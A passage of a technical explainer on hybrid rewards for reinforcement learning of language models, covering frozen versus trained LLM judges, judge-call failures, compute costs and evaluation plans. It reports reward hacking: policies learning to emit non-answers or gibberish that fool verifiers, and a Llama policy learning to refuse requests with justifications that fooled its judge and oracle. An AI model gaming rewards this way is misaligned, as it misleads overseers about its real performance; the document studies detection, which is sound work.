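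The high ratings for the other policies were also misleading. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters had learned to refuse requests and to justify the refusals in a way that earned high ratings from its judge and also from gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. On a creative-writing benchmark, it beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons. Training with a reasoning judge can thus lead a policy to exploit a flaw that much larger models share. This particular strategy should fail if the judge's prompt includes a reference answer, because a refusal doesn't match the reference.

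### The case for freezing

A frozen general-purpose judge needs no labelled verdicts, whereas Liu and colleagues used about 164,000 to fine-tune their judge. A developer can replace a frozen judge just by changing the model and checking the prompt, but would have to retrain a fine-tuned verifier to benefit from a better base model.

General-purpose models also have the advantage of breadth. *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark of graders in several fields, lists limited transfer between subjects as one of the main problems with verifiers. A general-purpose model can also take on a new grading task through its prompt. When Wang and colleagues tested solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning, gpt-oss-120b identified 45.9% of them, while the four specialised verifiers identified between 4.7% and 11.9%. The verifiers were built to compare final answers, so their low scores reflect their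 training more than a lack of ability.

Finally, freezing the judge's weights keeps its standard fixed. If the average reward rises, the judge can't have become more lenient, so the policy must have changed, though it may not have improved. If the judge also changes during training, rewards from different steps aren't directly comparable.

*Thomson* (2026) points out that even a frozen judge's scores vary between calls because the computation is not perfectly repeatable. GRPO treats this variation as a difference in quality between responses. The paper recommends scoring some responses several times and comparing the spread of those scores with the spread between different responses. If the two are similar, the ranking within a group is mostly noise.

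### The case against freezing

A frozen judge stays the same while the policy changes during a run, so if the policy starts to exploit a flaw in the judge, every later step will keep rewarding the exploit. The judge may also have to grade answers unlike those the developer tested it on. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a grader without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

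Some evidence suggests that this decline is avoidable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) adjusted a judge before training so that its stated probabilities matched how often answers were correct. During training, the average gap between the two was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for an unadjusted judge built on the same model. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. But each run covered only 25,600 responses, about as many as three steps of the runs by Huang and colleagues. In those runs, the policy began exploiting the verifier only after 200 to 450 steps.

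A frozen judge's graded scores may also become less useful as the policy improves. Once nearly every response gets a top score, the scores no longer help to rank them. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) describes this problem for prompted judges.

### Training the judge before or during the run

Developers can train the judge on the policy's own responses before the run begins, as Aggarwal and colleagues did in a recipe they call RLLM. In their experiments, this worked better than prompting a general-purpose judge, even the larger gpt-oss-120b, or training a judge on other models' responses. The recipe also covers instruction-following tasks with no answer key, although training the judge still requires examples with known verdicts.

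A trained judge can keep its advantage as the policy changes. *VeriCUA* (2026) compared a prompted judge with a trained version in two runs for an agent that operates computer programs. The trained judge agreed with an exact check of the outcome 81.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the prompted judge. The trained judge led by 4.2 points in the first half of the agent's training and 3.2 points in the second.

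Updating the judge during the run is harder. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains a judge to tell reference answers from the policy's answers, while the policy learns to write answers that the judge can't tell apart from the references. This requires several safeguards, including mixing older responses into the judge's training data so that it can still catch the policy's earlier tricks, and keeping the judge from improving so quickly that the policy has no useful signal left. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a similar approach called WebRL, which trains its reward model on the policy's recent attempts. The survey lists robustness under long training as an open problem.

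A simpler compromise is to freeze the judge within each run and repair it between runs. Gupta and Joshi describe fine-tuning a judge to reject non-answers it had previously accepted. Across ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets. A new search still found non-answers that the repaired judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time, so each repair needs a new audit before the next run.

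## What does a judge add to the cost and complexity of the training environment?

With a judge, part of the reward comes from a request to a second model instead of a quick function call, and that model needs its own server, prompt and parser. In two published experiments with small fallback graders, this made training 6% and 26% slower. A grader that writes long replies or runs on a slow service can double or triple the training time. A judge can also fail to return a verdict, and the reward a developer assigns in that case can push training in the wrong direction.

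### What the extra complexity consists of

Huang and colleagues conclude that model-based graders are more flexible than rules but can make the environment (everything around the policy that supplies problems and computes rewards) more complex and less robust. They say this is consistent with a 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues on monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior. Their own finding that the policy learned to fool their fine-tuned verifier supports the claim about robustness much better than the claim about complexity, which they did not measure.

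A rule-based check is a single function call, but to add a judge, a developer has to choose a model, run a server or pay for a hosted service, write a prompt, limit the length of replies, extract the verdict, and cap the number of simultaneous requests. In NVIDIA's NeMo Gym library, every judge needs at least two settings, one for which model server to call and one for how to call it. Each grader defines its own prompt, verdict labels and rewards.

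### One judge call, step by step

NVIDIA's *LLM as Judge* tutorial uses a grader that trains models not to refuse harmless requests, such as how to kill a Linux process. After the policy has finished its response, the grader does the following:

1. It inserts the request and the response into a prompt template, which contains worked examples and asks for a verdict on a new line.
2. It sends the prompt to the judge's server. The temperature is 0, so the judge always picks its most likely next word, and the reply can't exceed 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words).
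3. It searches the reply for two labels, COMPLIED and REFUSED, each in double square brackets, and takes whichever appears first.
4. It sets the reward to 1 for COMPLIED, 0 for REFUSED, and 0.5 if it finds neither.

NeMo Gym's grader for comparing an answer with a reference follows the same steps, with labels for "equal" and "not equal".

### What can go wrong with a call

A call to the judge may fail because the server times out, rejects the login or returns an error. The tutorial's grader gives a failed call a reward of 0.5, the same as an unreadable verdict. NVIDIA now tells developers to distinguish the two in new graders, because a failed call provides no information about the policy's response. According to NVIDIA's *nemo_gym.judge* documentation, the library tags the record of a failed call but still gives it a reward of 0. A training program that read the reward and ignored the tag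 would treat the response as wrong.

An unreadable verdict is different, because the judge did reply. NVIDIA's documentation treats it as a wrong answer, while its tutorial gives it the "unclear" reward. Scoring it makes more sense than discarding it, since a strange response from the policy may have caused it. For a fallback judge, 0 is safer than 0.5, which would reward the policy for responses that produce unreadable verdicts. But if the labels in the prompt don't match the ones in the parser, every verdict is unreadable, and a score of 0 silently reduces the hybrid reward to the rule-based check alone.

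NVIDIA lets each developer decide how to handle empty replies from the judge. One likely cause of these replies is that a reasoning judge reaches its token limit before giving a verdict. This probably happens most often with complicated answers, which are the ones the judge is supposed to recover, so retrying with a higher limit seems better than assigning a reward of 0.

An overloaded judge server causes many failures at once, typically when a whole batch of responses arrives together. NVIDIA recommends adding capacity or sending fewer requests at a time, so that some requests wait instead of failing.

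Two further problems are harder to notice because the verdict looks normal. The parser can pick up a label that the judge mentioned only in its reasoning, so NVIDIA recommends removing the reasoning before searching for the label. The judge may also favor whichever answer comes first in the prompt. A developer can call the judge again with the answers swapped, but if the verdicts differ, the developer still has to decide which one to use.

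### How the reward for a failed call changes training

In the first section's group of eight responses, four are correct, and the check accepts two of those. Suppose the judge would grade the other six accurately, but the call for one of the correct answers among them times out. The table shows the advantages under different ways of handling the failure.

| Handling of the failed call | Correct answer that timed out | Other correct answers | Wrong answers |
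|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Reward of 0 | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Reward of 0.5 | +0.13 | +1.21 | −0.94 |
| Left out of the group | none | +1.15 | −0.87 |

If a correct answer gets a reward of 0 because a server was slow, that reward is a false negative, and training discourages the answer. A reward of 0.5 does less harm here, but it shifts the group's average and so changes the advantage of every other answer in the group.

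On a hard problem, giving an answer a reward of 0.5 when its judge call times out is worse than giving it 0. If all eight answers are wrong and one call times out, the rewards are one 0.5 and seven 0s. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the answer whose call timed out gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had earned 1. With a reward of 0, the group would have no effect on the policy.

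Leaving the response out of the update avoids both errors. Senghaas and colleagues did this when training INTELLECT-3, masking the response if the isolated program that runs submitted code failed. The same treatment would suit a failed judge call.

Failed calls also distort the average reward that developers watch during a run. In the earlier example with 1,000 responses, the check accepts 516 and the judge adds 62, for an average of 0.578. If the judge's server goes down, the average drops to 0.516 if failed calls earn 0, or rises to 0.758 if they earn 0.5, even though the policy is no better or worse.

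In a fallback design, leaving failed calls out of the average doesn't fully solve this problem, because the judge is called only on answers that the check rejected. If 10% of the calls fail at random, the average over the remaining responses rises from 0.578 to about 0.60. If every call fails, it rises to 1, because only accepted answers remain. Developers should therefore retry failed calls, record how many still fail, and pause the run during an outage.

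### How many calls a run makes

In Huang and colleagues' runs, each step had 8,192 responses to 1,024 problems. If the rule-based check rejects half of the responses, the judge receives 4,096 calls per step. Their run on Skywork-OR1 lasted 700 steps, which at that rate would require about 2.9 million calls. If 1% of these failed, about 41 calls would fail per step, affecting the response groups for roughly 40 of the 1,024 problems.

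Over the three days that such a run took, 2.9 million calls would average 11 per second. But the calls arrive in bursts, so the limit on simultaneous requests matters. NVIDIA's example configuration for comparing answers allows 64. At five seconds per call, the 4,096 calls in one step would take more than five minutes, while an entire step in a three-day run of 700 steps lasts about six. A developer would need to allow more simultaneous requests, use a faster judge, or start judging while the policy is still writing other responses.

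The load on a fallback judge falls as the policy improves. With 8,192 responses per step, the judge gets about 6,600 calls when the rule-based check accepts 20% of them and about 2,500 when it accepts 70%. A server that is large enough late in the run may therefore be too small at the start. Extra judge calls per response multiply the load. One of NVIDIA's graders, for example, makes a separate call for each criterion on a list.

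### Measured costs

The table compares training time with a second grader to training time with the rule-based check alone.

| Experiment | Second grader | Responses it reads | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Frozen 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model | Rejected ones | 1.26 |
| Xu and colleagues | TinyV, which outputs only a label | Rejected ones | 1.06 per step |
| Xu and colleagues | TinyV-Think, which reasons first | Rejected ones | About 3 |
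| Zhang, Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o, limited to two requests per second | All | 1.7 to 2.2 |

A 26% increase adds about 19 hours to a three-day run on 32 GPUs, or nearly 600 GPU-hours. The 26% figure is the only one of the four measurements that comes from a frozen, general-purpose judge used as a fallback.

Xu and colleagues show how much the length of the judge's reply matters. Training took 18.7 hours with TinyV and 53.7 hours with the version that writes an analysis before its verdict. The resulting policies performed about equally well, so the researchers kept the faster one. (The table's figure of about 3 combines this ratio with TinyV's own 6%.)

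Huang and colleagues' judge also reasons before giving its verdict, yet it added only 26%. This may be because their policy could write up to 8,192 tokens per response, versus 3,072 in the TinyV comparison, which would make judging a smaller part of each step. The two teams also used different hardware and may have run their graders with different efficiency.

The timings from Zhang, Ma and colleagues reflect a slow connection more than the general overhead of using a judge. The researchers limited GPT-4o to two requests per second to simulate scarce resources, and they trained on one problem at a time. With the smallest policy on grade-school problems, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took 768 minutes with the judge and 435 with rules. Across all their comparisons with rules, the judge added between 10 and 26 seconds per problem. Each problem had eight responses, so the rate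 limit accounts for only four of those seconds, and most of the rest was probably spent waiting for replies. At two requests per second, the 4,096 calls in the earlier example would take 34 minutes per step.

### Sharing GPUs or running a separate server

A judge can run on the policy's GPUs or on its own. Huang and colleagues ran theirs on the policy's GPUs and moved it out of GPU memory whenever it was idle. This needs no extra hardware, but the judge and the policy have to share memory and computing time. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge takes up about 3 GB and a 7-billion-parameter one about 14 GB, out of the 80 GB on each of their GPUs. A much larger judge may not fit beside the policy.

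*RollPacker* (2025) reduces the GPU memory a judge needs when it shares GPUs with the policy. At least half of the judge's weights stay in ordinary computer memory and move to the GPU layer by layer as the judge needs them. The transfers take time, but some of that time overlaps with the policy's writing, because the system judges finished responses while the policy is still working on the longest ones. Judging in parallel was 1.18 to 1.48 times as fast as waiting for all responses first.

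A separate server avoids the competition but can waste hardware. *RollArt* (2025) reports a run that reserved four GPUs for a judge with 7 billion parameters and 28 for the policy's attempts at software tasks. The judge's GPUs were busy only 7.4% of the time on average. A fallback judge would leave them idle even more, because it reads only rejected answers. RollArt's solution depends on the judge being frozen. Since the judge's weights never change, any available machine can load a copy, grade some responses and then return to other work.

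Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards*, go further and move GPUs between writing responses, judging and updating the policy as demand changes. On 128 GPUs, their system had 1.8 to 2.1 times the throughput of one where all three tasks took turns on the same GPUs, and 1.5 to 2.0 times that of one with fixed groups of GPUs. Freezing the judge helps here too, because the system has to distribute new weights only for the policy. The gains would probably be smaller with a fallback judge, which has less work to do.

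When an agent takes many steps, training can also save time by starting the judging before the agent finishes. *SeekJudge* (2026) grades agents that operate a computer, and it starts processing their screenshots and actions while they work. Only the last stage of judging has to wait until they finish. A judge that compares final answers can't start early on a response, because the answer comes at the end.

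### Keeping the judge the same

To repeat an experiment, a developer needs the same judge. If the judge is an open-weight model, the developer needs to save the exact weights, the prompt, the parser, the settings for generating replies and the version of the software that runs the model. Senghaas and colleagues package each training environment as a separate module with its own version number, and developers can fix the versions of the software it depends on. Developers also need to save the exact configuration of the rule-based check, since two configurations of Math-Verify can disagree about many answers.

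A frozen judge can still give different verdicts on the same answer. In their static tests, Huang and colleagues ran the reasoning judges at a temperature of 0.6 to reduce repetition, which makes the judges' output random. A temperature of 0 removes this randomness, though small differences in computation can still change a verdict. Saving every reply from the judge lets a developer check later why a response earned its reward.

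A hosted model is easier to set up, but its provider can change or withdraw it. If the provider withdraws it between runs, the experiment cannot be repeated exactly. Changing it during a run is worse, because the grading standard then shifts partway through. Requesting a dated version, where one is offered, reduces this risk, but only while that version stays available. An open-weight judge, if it is accurate enough, is better for a run that lasts several days and that others should be able to reproduce.

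### When the flexibility repays the cost

A judge's flexibility mainly helps developers cover a new kind of answer by changing a prompt, whereas a rule-based check would need new code. NVIDIA recommends a deterministic check for exact matches, multiple-choice questions and programs with tests, because it is faster, cheaper and more stable. It recommends a judge for answers that are worded differently but mean the same thing, and for qualities that are hard to define in code.

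The cost of a fallback judge depends on how many answers the check rejects, and the benefit depends on how many of those are correct. Suppose again that 600 of 1,000 answers are correct and that the judge recovers half of the correct answers the check rejects.

| Recall of the check | Calls to the judge | Correct answers recovered | Calls per recovered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, as on MATH | 430 | 15 | 29 |
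| 0.86, the average Huang and colleagues report | 484 | 42 | 12 |
| 0.47, as in general science | 718 | 159 | 5 |

The judge costs more in total on science questions than on MATH, but each recovered answer costs about a sixth as much. Setting up the server, parser and failure handling takes about the same work in every row, so that work is hardest to justify where the rule-based check already works well.

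Huang and colleagues' extra 26% of training time seems worthwhile even on DeepscaleR, where Math-Verify's recall is 0.94, because accuracy rose by 2.3 points. A developer with a similar dataset could reasonably accept that increase for a small judge on shared GPUs, but would have much less reason to accept a run that takes twice as long.

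## How should a hybrid reward be evaluated?

The best test of a hybrid reward is to train policies with and without the judge, using equal compute and several random seeds, and compare them on new problems. This takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to start with smaller tests, which can expose a faulty check or a judge that is easy to exploit before training starts. During training, an independent grader can show whether the policy has begun to exploit the reward. But neither the smaller tests nor the grader can show that the judge produces a better policy.

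### Testing the rules

A fallback judge never reads the answers that the rule-based check accepts, so a team should look for the check's false positives before adding a judge. *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, published in June 2026, uses fuzzing for this, which means running a program on many automatically altered inputs to find where it fails. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose some problems with known answers.
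2. Generate responses with particular features, such as two contradictory final answers or a missing answer marker, and record whether each response is correct.
3. Run the check and a stricter version of it on every response.
4. Read the responses that the check accepts and the stricter version rejects.

This exposed the faulty mathematics check described earlier, which used the first number in a response and accepted most of the wrong responses. Math-Verify did much better. In a smaller test, it accepted all 40 correct responses and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. All ten contained the right value but didn't mark it as the final answer, so they were wrong only under the paper's strict format rule.

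A checker built on SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra, accepted the same 40 correct responses and none of the wrong ones. But it failed to parse 24 of the 100 responses, compared with 10 for Math-Verify. A check rejects whatever it can't parse, so a low false positive rate may only reflect poor parsing. In the same paper, a validator for tool calls accepted none of 80 wrong calls because it couldn't parse any of them. Teams should count parsing failures separately.

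The paper also measured how many tries it took to find a response that the faulty mathematics check wrongly accepted. A search through a fixed pool of response templates needed at most two tries in 94 of 100 trials, and never more than four. If the search picked templates at random, about three quarters of the templates must have triggered the bug. The experiments didn't train a language model, so they don't show how quickly a real policy would find such a bug.

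Fuzzing finds only the kinds of bugs that someone thought to test for. A team can look for false negatives with rewrites like Xin's, which change the form of a reference answer but not its meaning.

### Testing the judge on the answers it will read

Precision and recall for the whole hybrid can be high even when the judge is weak, because the rule-based check decides most of the easy cases. On Skywork-OR1, for example, the hybrid that Huang and colleagues used in training had a precision of 95%, although about half of the answers its judge accepted were wrong. The overall figures show how accurate the reward is, but a team also needs precision and recall on the answers the check rejected to see what the judge contributes.

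The sample of rejected answers also has to be large. Suppose the check has a recall of 0.94, as Math-Verify does on DeepscaleR, and the judge recovers half of the correct answers the check misses. The judge raises J only if it accepts fewer than 3% of wrong answers. If one rejected answer in six is correct, 1,200 labelled rejections contain about 200 correct answers and 1,000 wrong ones, enough to measure the judge's recall to within about 7 percentage points and an acceptance rate of 2% to within about 1 point. With only 100 rejections, a team could hardly tell a judge that accepts 2% of wrong answers from one that accepts 5%.

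The wrong answers should come from the policy the team will train, not from a stronger model as in the tests by Huang and colleagues, because different policies make different kinds of mistakes. But a weak starting policy produces few correct answers that the rule-based check misses, so the team may need a stronger model's responses to measure the judge's recall. The team should repeat the test on later checkpoints because the policy's answers change during training.

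Reporting results by difficulty also helps, because an average could hide poor performance on hard problems, where a fallback judge is most useful. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a grader without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

### Trying to fool the judge

Ordinary responses contain few meaningless answers, so a team has to write some. Huang and colleagues used 13 kinds. They had seen two of these, single symbols and gibberish, in their own training runs, and they added the other 11 to test a wider range. They tried one random example of each kind on each of 471 problems.

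A good result is only weak evidence that the judge is safe. If a judge accepts none of 471 examples of one kind, its true acceptance rate could still be about 0.6%. The test may also miss the phrases that work best. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that searched a judge's own likely outputs for phrases that change its verdict. It found phrases that raised the false positive rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. More realistic phrases raised the rate to at most 58%.

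A bad result on this test doesn't prove that training will fail either. The frozen judge that Huang and colleagues used did badly on it, but their policy didn't exploit the judge.

### An oracle reward during training

The training reward can rise because the policy solves more problems or because it fools the judge. As Moya and colleagues proved, the training logs can't distinguish between these, and even a team that knows some accepted answers are wrong can't reliably tell from the logs which ones. The team therefore needs an oracle reward from a more trusted grader. Huang and colleagues computed theirs as follows:

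1. At each checkpoint, sample 1,000 training problems.
2. Generate responses with the current policy.
3. Have GPT-4o decide whether the answers match the references.
4. Compare the average of these grades with the average training reward.

If the two averages move apart, the policy is probably exploiting the judge. But the difference can understate the problem, because false positives and false negatives cancel out. In the earlier example with 1,000 responses, the average reward is 0.578 and the true accuracy is 0.600, so the reward looks slightly too strict even though a third of the judge's acceptances are wrong.

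A more sensitive measure is the share of the judge's acceptances that the oracle rejects. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar measure for models that answer questions about images. It takes the outputs that earn a higher reward than the model's outputs did before reinforcement learning, and reports how many the oracle classifies as reward hacking.

To validate GPT-4o's labels, Huang and colleagues had two people independently label 1,000 answers, 200 from each of five datasets. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

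κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. The result was 0.93 overall and 0.91 on both Skywork-OR1 and general science, the two datasets where rule-based checks miss the most correct answers.

This agreement is high but may not be enough to measure small errors. If 60% of answers are correct, p_e is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and a kappa of 0.93 implies that GPT-4o and a person disagree on about 34 answers in 1,000. The judge in the example adds only 20 wrong answers. GPT-4o can therefore detect a large gap, such as the 0.2 that Huang and colleagues saw in general science, but it can't reliably measure an error of one or two percentage points.

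### What if the policy fools the oracle too?

A language model used as an oracle also has flaws. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which GPT-4o accepted 14.6% of responses that were only a symbol or a stock opening phrase. In the runs by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o must have rejected most of the meaningless answers, since the oracle reward fell as the policy collapsed. But if a policy learns to exploit a flaw that the judge and the oracle share, both rewards rise and comparing them won't detect the exploit.

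This happened in experiments by Liu and colleagues, where invented refusals fooled both the training judge and the oracle, gpt-oss-120b, even though the researchers had expected such tricks and added a rule against them to the oracle's prompt. The training judge had learned to grade by imitating gpt-oss-120b, which probably made the two more likely to share flaws.

One precaution is to choose an oracle from a different model family than the judge. This is easy but does not always work, since GPT-4.1, which meets this condition, also misjudged the refusals. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that their combined votes were worth about two independent ones.

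People can also read a random sample of the answers the judge accepted at each checkpoint. If 10% of the accepted answers are meaningless, a sample of 50 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one. People will easily recognise gibberish, even though they can make mistakes on difficult mathematics.

The most reliable option is an exact oracle, a program that computes the true reward. Arunkumar and colleagues had to choose a narrow task to make this possible. In a mathematics run, problems with whole-number answers can serve a similar purpose. The rule-based check makes almost no mistakes on them, so nearly every answer that it rejects and the judge accepts is wrong. Counting these answers takes no extra work and would reveal tricks that fool the judge on any question, but not errors that occur only with complicated answers.

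### Comparing trained policies

To find out whether the judge improves the policy, a team has to train the hybrid and at least one alternative. Each alternative answers a different question:

| Comparison run | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Check alone, with as much GPU time as the hybrid | Is the judge worth more than extra training? |
| Judge alone | Does the rule-based check still help? |
| Check, plus random acceptances at the judge's rate | Do the judge's verdicts matter? |

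If the judge adds 26% to training time, as it did for Huang and colleagues, the team should compare a hybrid run of 700 steps with a check-only run of about 880.

The third comparison tests whether the policy benefits from the judge's accuracy or just from more frequent rewards. In the example, the judge accepts 62 of the 484 rejected answers, and 42 of the 62 are correct. A run that accepts 62 at random instead would reward about 11 correct answers and 51 wrong ones. If that run does as well as the hybrid, the judge's verdicts are not the reason for any gain.

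Each reward needs several training runs with different seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. Suppose final scores have a standard deviation of one point across seeds. The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a gain of 2.3 points could easily be due to chance. With five runs per reward, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points, and the same gain would be convincing.

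The team should report the final checkpoint as well as the best one, because the best one alone can hide a later collapse. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy on DeepscaleR with a fine-tuned verifier, its best checkpoint slightly outperformed training with the rule-based check alone, but the policy later collapsed.

The test scores should come from a grader that was not used in the reward. If the judge grades the test, any incorrect answers it wrongly accepts also raise the test score. If the rule-based check grades it, a policy trained with the judge may lose marks for correct answers in unfamiliar forms. Gupta and Joshi report that different ways of extracting the answer can shift scores on MATH by up to 10 points, so the choice of grader can matter more than the judge itself.

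### Why a higher score may not show that the reward works

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards of 0 or 1. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Even rewarding a particular wrong answer to each problem added 24.1 points. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from random rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

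Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues think the cap on the size of each update in GRPO favours whatever the policy already does often. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes code as part of its reasoning, and it was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of responses with code from 65% to over 90%.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute Qwen2.5's gains from uninformative rewards to leaked test problems. When they showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each problem, it answered 53.6% correctly on MATH-500 but 2.0% on a benchmark released after the model. When they trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that uninformative rewards make Qwen2.5 models recall memorised answers.

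Leaks can't be the whole explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too, and calculated that the cap's effect is too small to guide learning. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on synthetic problems, but only from certain stages of a model's original training. Results also varied widely between runs. In one set of 16 with random rewards, accuracy rose by 4.5 points on average, but from 13.5% to 80.0% in the best run. A team that trained once, or reported only its best run, could be badly misled.

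Some of the reported gain may also come from a starting score that was too low, a criticism Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make of several reinforcement learning papers. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper, mentions a starting score of 64.3% instead of 49.4%. Starting from 64.3%, random rewards would have added only 6.5 points and correct rewards 14.2. The difference between the two runs is 7.7 points with either baseline, which is a good reason to compare a hybrid with a check-only run instead of with the untrained policy.

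The contamination data also provide a rough test of whether memorised answers explain the 2.3-point gain from the frozen judge. Wu and colleagues measured how often Qwen2.5-7B, the policy in that experiment, could complete a problem word for word from its first 60%. The rate was 21.2% for MATH-500, 13.3% for AIME 2024 and 0.4% for Minerva Math. Adding the judge raised scores by 2.4, 5.1 and 3.7 points respectively. Minerva Math showed almost no sign of leakage but gained more than MATH-500, which showed the most, so memorised answers probably don't explain the gain. With three tests and one run per grader, this is only suggestive.

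### A protocol for reporting results

In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi recommend a list of items that every study should report, in response to gaps they found in the literature. Of the 46 training studies, 44 rely on Qwen models, and several central results depend on a single seed or one policy-judge pair. The table applies the main items to the frozen-judge experiment by Huang and colleagues, which predates the list.

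| Item to report | Frozen-judge experiment |
|---|---|
| Error rates on the policy's own responses, at the start and end | Only on other models' responses |
| Tests of the judge with non-answers | Yes |
| Oracle reward beside the training reward | Yes |
| Final and best checkpoints | Detailed scores for the best only |
| Several seeds, or the variation between runs | No |
| More than one model family | No, only Qwen |
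| Runs with random and format-only rewards | No |
| Benchmarks newer than the model, and a test for leaks | No |

The experiment does well on the items that detect reward hacking and poorly on those that establish the size of a gain.

Gupta and Joshi also recommend reporting results for individual problems, because averages can hide losses. In one study of models that learned from their own majority answers, 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved and only 0.7% were newly solved, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose. Gupta and Joshi warn against using entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are, as a sign that training is going well. Chen and colleagues found that lower entropy doesn't guarantee better performance.

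The list leaves out equal compute and the judge's accuracy on rejected answers, both of which matter for hybrids in particular. It also has no thresholds, so a team has to decide which results would count against the judge.

### An example of an evaluation plan

Suppose a team wants to add a frozen general-purpose judge to Math-Verify, to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on problems like those in DeepscaleR. It could proceed as follows:

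1. Fuzz Math-Verify, try its other configurations, and keep the best one.
2. Collect about 1,200 rejected answers from the policy and a stronger model, have people label them, and run the judge on them. If the judge recovers half of the missed answers, continue only if it accepts fewer than 3% of the wrong ones.
3. Test the judge with non-answers on several hundred problems. If it accepts any kind more than 1% of the time, change the prompt or the model.
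4. Train one hybrid policy. Every 50 steps, regrade 1,000 responses with a model from another family and have a person read 50 of the judge's acceptances. Stop if the share of wrong acceptances rises at two checkpoints in a row.
5. Train three seeds each of the hybrid, the check alone with equal GPU time, and the check with random acceptances. Repeat the first two with a policy from another model family.
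6. Compare the final checkpoints on problems published after the policies' training data, using a grader that played no part in any of the rewards.

The nine runs with the first policy in step 5 would take about 21,000 GPU-hours if each were the size of Huang and colleagues' runs. A smaller policy would take fewer GPU-hours, but training it might not expose the same flaws in the judge.

The team should drop the judge if the hybrid's average final score is not clearly higher than that of the rule-based check alone when both use equal GPU time. If scores have a standard deviation of one point across seeds, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of about 0.8 points. A reasonable threshold is twice that, or 1.6 points, and the team should set it before seeing the results. The team should also drop the judge if random acceptances work just as well as the judge's.
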